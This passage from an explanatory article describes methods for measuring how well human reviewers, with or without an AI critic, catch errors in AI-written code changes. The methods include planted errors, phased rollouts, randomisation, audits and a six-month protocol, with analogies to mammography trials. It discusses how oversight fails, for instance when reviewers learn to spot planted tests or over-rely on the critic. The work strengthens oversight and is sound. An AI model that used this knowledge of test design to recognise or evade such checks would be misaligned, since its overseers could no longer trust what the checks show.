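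Researchers must also find the errors that everyone missed, or they can't calculate a catch rate. In Sweden, this took a cancer registry and a two-year wait. By the time the final results appeared, a newer version of the software was available. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that, in Norwegian data, the newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the version used in the trial. Lång and colleagues plan to keep the trial's mammograms to run new versions on them, which will show how the software's scores change but not how radiologists respond to the new scores.

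Few companies could run a trial like this for each new AI critic. Cheaper designs are less realistic or less precise, but a company can combine them so that one makes up for what another lacks.

### Planting known errors in ordinary work

In a seeded test, researchers plant known errors in someone's normal work without announcing them, record whether the person catches them, and remove them before they do harm. Thirty-five planted errors are enough for the first estimate in the table, and nobody has to search thousands of items for errors reviewers missed.

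One precedent is threat image projection, airport security software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, records whether the screener reports them, and then reveals that they were tests. Evans and colleagues applied the same idea by adding mammograms to radiologists' clinical workload, and Anthropic did so by planting dangerous commands.

The results can also be used to estimate roughly how many real errors got through. Suppose reviewers catch 24 of 40 planted errors, or 60%, and catch 30 real errors in the same period. If real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones, there were about 50 real errors, and about 20 got through. The number that got through is higher if real errors are harder to catch.

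The main weakness of seeded tests is the assumption that planted errors resemble the AI system's own. Engineers tend to invent errors that other engineers can recognise, while an AI system's own mistakes may look entirely plausible. The model judges that Kenton and colleagues tested had trouble recognising an AI's own wrong answers. It is therefore better to plant errors that the AI system really made. Researchers should include some that reviewers caught and some that reached users, because using only errors that reviewers missed would make the test too hard.

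Staff may also learn to recognise the tests. A planted change might have an unusual timestamp or touch a part of the program that nobody is working on. Researchers can check for this by asking outside engineers to pick out the planted changes from a mixture of planted and ordinary ones. They can also plant corrected versions of the same changes, so that a reviewer who learns to spot a plant still has to decide whether it contains an error. The corrected versions also let researchers measure how often reviewers block good work.

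Planting errors makes errors more common, which may make people more alert. One planted error per 200 items would double a natural error rate of 0.5%. The extra alertness is part of the safeguard if the company keeps planting errors permanently, but if it stops when the study ends, the study will overstate how well people check afterwards. Immediate feedback, like that given to airport screeners, creates a similar problem because it trains people while researchers measure their performance.

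### Introducing the aid in stages

Paskov and colleagues list phased rollouts among the solutions that practitioners proposed for uplift studies. In a phased rollout, a company gives the AI aid to some teams before others and compares the teams during the months when only some have it. This takes little extra effort, because companies seldom introduce a tool everywhere on the same day.

The weakest design compares everyone before and after AI is introduced, so it also picks up the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. Danish researchers used this design to study cancer screening in the Copenhagen area. According to Gommers, they found that cancer detection rose by 17%, false alarms fell by 32% and readings fell by 34%. These results point the same way as those of the Swedish trial, which used an earlier version of the same AI.

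A comparison group deals with much of this problem. Suppose one team's catch rate rises from 50% to 62% after it receives a critic. Over the same months, a team still waiting for the critic goes from 50% to 57%, perhaps because the coding agent's mistakes have become easier to spot. The critic's estimated effect is the 12-point rise minus the 7-point rise, or 5 points. This estimate is sound only if both teams would have changed by the same amount without the critic. Randomizing the order in which teams receive it makes that more likely, since managers might otherwise start with their most enthusiastic team or their most troubled one.

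Letting people decide when to use the aid can bias even a very large study. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers 463,094 women in Germany and reports 17.6% higher cancer detection with AI. But radiologists chose whether to use AI for each examination. If they used it more often when something looked suspicious, the AI group would have contained more cancers from the start. The researchers can adjust for the differences they recorded, but perhaps not for a radiologist's first impression.

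A phased rollout measures the whole effect of introducing the aid, including any change in how teams divide their work. But it does not show which errors reviewers missed, so researchers also need to plant errors or run an audit.

### Randomising the aid within live work

Software can also randomize whether the aid appears, but the timing affects which cases are included. The Swedish system randomized each examination after the radiographer had taken the images, and only 0.2% of women opted out of the trial, so the comparison included nearly all cases. In METR's second study of programmers, by contrast, many developers held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. A company testing a critic should therefore randomize each change only after it has entered the review queue.

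Randomising each change separately means that every reviewer works both with and without the critic, so differences in skill largely cancel out. But reviewers may learn from the critic what to look for, which would also improve their unaided reviews and lead the study to understate the critic's benefit. Or they may get used to its help and search less carefully when it is missing, as Pedersen and colleagues suggested could happen in colonoscopy. The study would then overstate the benefit.

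Giving some reviewers the critic for several months avoids this switching and is closer to how people would use it. But the study then needs more reviewers, because the two groups now contain different people.

### Measuring again over months

Lång and colleagues warn that if AI proves safe, radiologists may come to rely on it too much. An average over the whole trial could hide this change. In a workplace study, researchers can plant errors throughout and compare the early months with the later ones.

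Tracking changes in reviewers' catch rate requires many planted errors. With 40 planted errors a month and a catch rate of about 60%, each monthly figure has a margin of error of 15 percentage points. To have a good chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 60% between two periods, researchers would need about 350 errors in each. A small team can therefore detect a large drop in the catch rate but not a gradual decline.

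The study also needs a group that continues to work without the aid. If catch rates fall in both groups, the cause may be harder work or growing familiarity with the tests. If they fall only in the aided group, over-reliance is a more likely explanation. If people who have used the aid for months do worse than the unaided group once it is taken away, they may have lost skill, or at least the habit of searching for themselves.

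### Auditing what people approved

Planted errors show how people handle errors that researchers already know about. To learn about other errors, a company can have experts examine a random sample of approved items much more thoroughly.

Suppose reviewers block 90 faulty changes and approve 20,000 others. Auditors examine 1,000 of the approved changes and find 3 errors. That suggests about 60 errors among the 20,000, so the reviewers caught roughly 60% of all errors. But an estimate based on three errors is very imprecise. The reviewers could plausibly have missed anywhere from 12 to 175 errors, which corresponds to a catch rate between 88% and 34%. Even if the auditors had found no errors, the reviewers could still have missed about 60.

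Auditors can learn more from the same effort by sampling risky changes at a higher rate, such as those the critic flagged and the reviewer approved anyway. They must weight the results to account for each change's chance of selection. They also need to sample some changes that nobody thought risky, or they will not find the errors that both the critic and the reviewer missed.

The auditors will miss some errors too, so the audit will understate the number that got through. Researchers can estimate how many the auditors miss by planting known errors in the sample. They can also have two auditors check the same sample independently. If one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 8 are the same, the total is probably about 15 (12 × 10/8), one more than the 14 they found between them. The calculation assumes that each auditor is as likely to find the errors the other missed as the ones the other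 found. If the same errors are hard for both, the estimate will be too low.

Some decisions may have no agreed right answer. For example, experts can disagree about whether a design will be hard to maintain, and more auditing won't settle the disagreement. A company should report these cases separately, along with how often its experts disagreed, instead of labeling each one "right" or "wrong". Later failures provide some evidence, but a poor design may never be counted if it doesn't cause a visible failure.

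### A protocol for testing an AI critic

A hypothetical company has 110 engineers who each review about 20 AI-written changes a day, and about 0.5% of the changes contain a serious error. The company wants to know whether an AI critic that comments on each change helps the engineers catch more errors over six months. The following design combines planted errors, random assignment, an audit and a phased rollout.

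1. **Define success.** Before starting, the researchers publish a plan that says what counts as a serious error. The main result will be the share of planted errors that reviewers block. They also decide what gain would justify the critic's cost, and how many extra good changes reviewers could block before the critic did more harm than good.

2. **Prepare the errors.** They collect 132 faulty changes that the company's coding agent really produced, and make a corrected version of each. Outside engineers check that the faults are real and that the changes don't look like tests.

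3. **Assign the critic.** They divide the reviewers by experience and draw lots within each group, so that 55 get the critic and 55 don't. Both use the same review screen, with the critic's panel empty for the unaided group.

4. **Plant the errors.** Each faulty change goes to five reviewers with the critic and five without it, so both groups face the same errors. Each reviewer sees about two planted errors a month, along with corrected versions of other changes. A separate control prevents any planted error from reaching the live product, whatever the reviewer decides.

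5. **Audit real approvals.** Auditors who don't know which group a change came from examine a random 4,000 of the approved changes. If reviewers catch real errors about as well as planted ones, the auditors should find about three. If reviewers catch only 20% of the real ones, they should find about 16. The audit is too small to compare the two groups, but it can show whether the planted errors were far too easy. At half an hour per change, it would take one engineer about a year.

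6. **Compare the groups.** The researchers keep everyone in their assigned group, including people who ignored the critic. They report the catch rate, the good changes blocked and the time spent in each month.

7. **Take the critic away.** For one more month, the aided group works without it. With two planted errors per reviewer, the margin of error is about 11 points, so this step would reveal only a large loss of skill. Afterwards, everyone gets the critic.

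The study would plant 1,320 errors among 264,000 changes, raising the share that contain an error from 0.5% to about 1%. Suppose unaided reviewers catch 80% of planted errors on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between reviewers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 90%, the company would need about 62 reviewers at the usual threshold of *P* < 0.05, or about 106 at the stricter threshold of *P* < 0.005. A company with only 20 reviewers could use this design, but it would have to accept a much less certain answer or combine its results with those of other companies.

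The most informative secondary comparison is how often aided and unaided reviewers catch the planted errors that the critic missed. If aided reviewers catch fewer, they are probably reassured by the critic's silence. The researchers should also calculate how many errors the critic would have stopped on its own and how many good changes it would have blocked. If reviewers with the critic do no better than the critic alone on either count, the company is getting little from their judgment.

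### What the 2026 guidelines require

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, published in May 2026, sets out 33 guidelines for studies like this one. They have no legal force, but the paper proposes that funders and regulators use them to judge evidence. They cover the three kinds of validity that Paskov and colleagues use, as well as the strength of the statistics and the openness of the research.

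Much of the protocol above follows these guidelines. They call for a public plan, a single main outcome chosen in advance, and interfaces that differ only in the AI's help. Researchers should collect background data before random assignment and check how much each person used the AI. They should plan the sample size around *P* < 0.005 and report the effect size with a confidence interval. They should expect to need about four times as many participants to test whether the AI helps some kinds of people more than others. They must also look for harms in both groups, including over-reliance and loss of skill, and report them even if they are not statistically significant.

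The guidelines distinguish between saying what was done, sharing the data and materials, having an outsider verify them, and having other researchers repeat the work. A company testing its own critic may not want to publish its code, but it could still let an independent team check the planted errors and rerun the analysis.

The paper also includes a template for stating results that prevents a company from claiming too much. For the imagined study, the claim might read: "Among 110 reviewers at one company, access to this version of the critic raised the share of planted errors blocked by 9 percentage points (95% interval 4 to 14) over six months, compared with the same review process without it. Applying this result to other companies, critics or kinds of error requires more evidence."

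None of the 33 guidelines specifically covers how common errors should be in the test set, so a study could follow them all and still use a set in which half the answers are wrong. The guidelines also leave out observational studies and most phased rollouts without random assignment, which may be all a small company can manage. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines makes studies more reliable.
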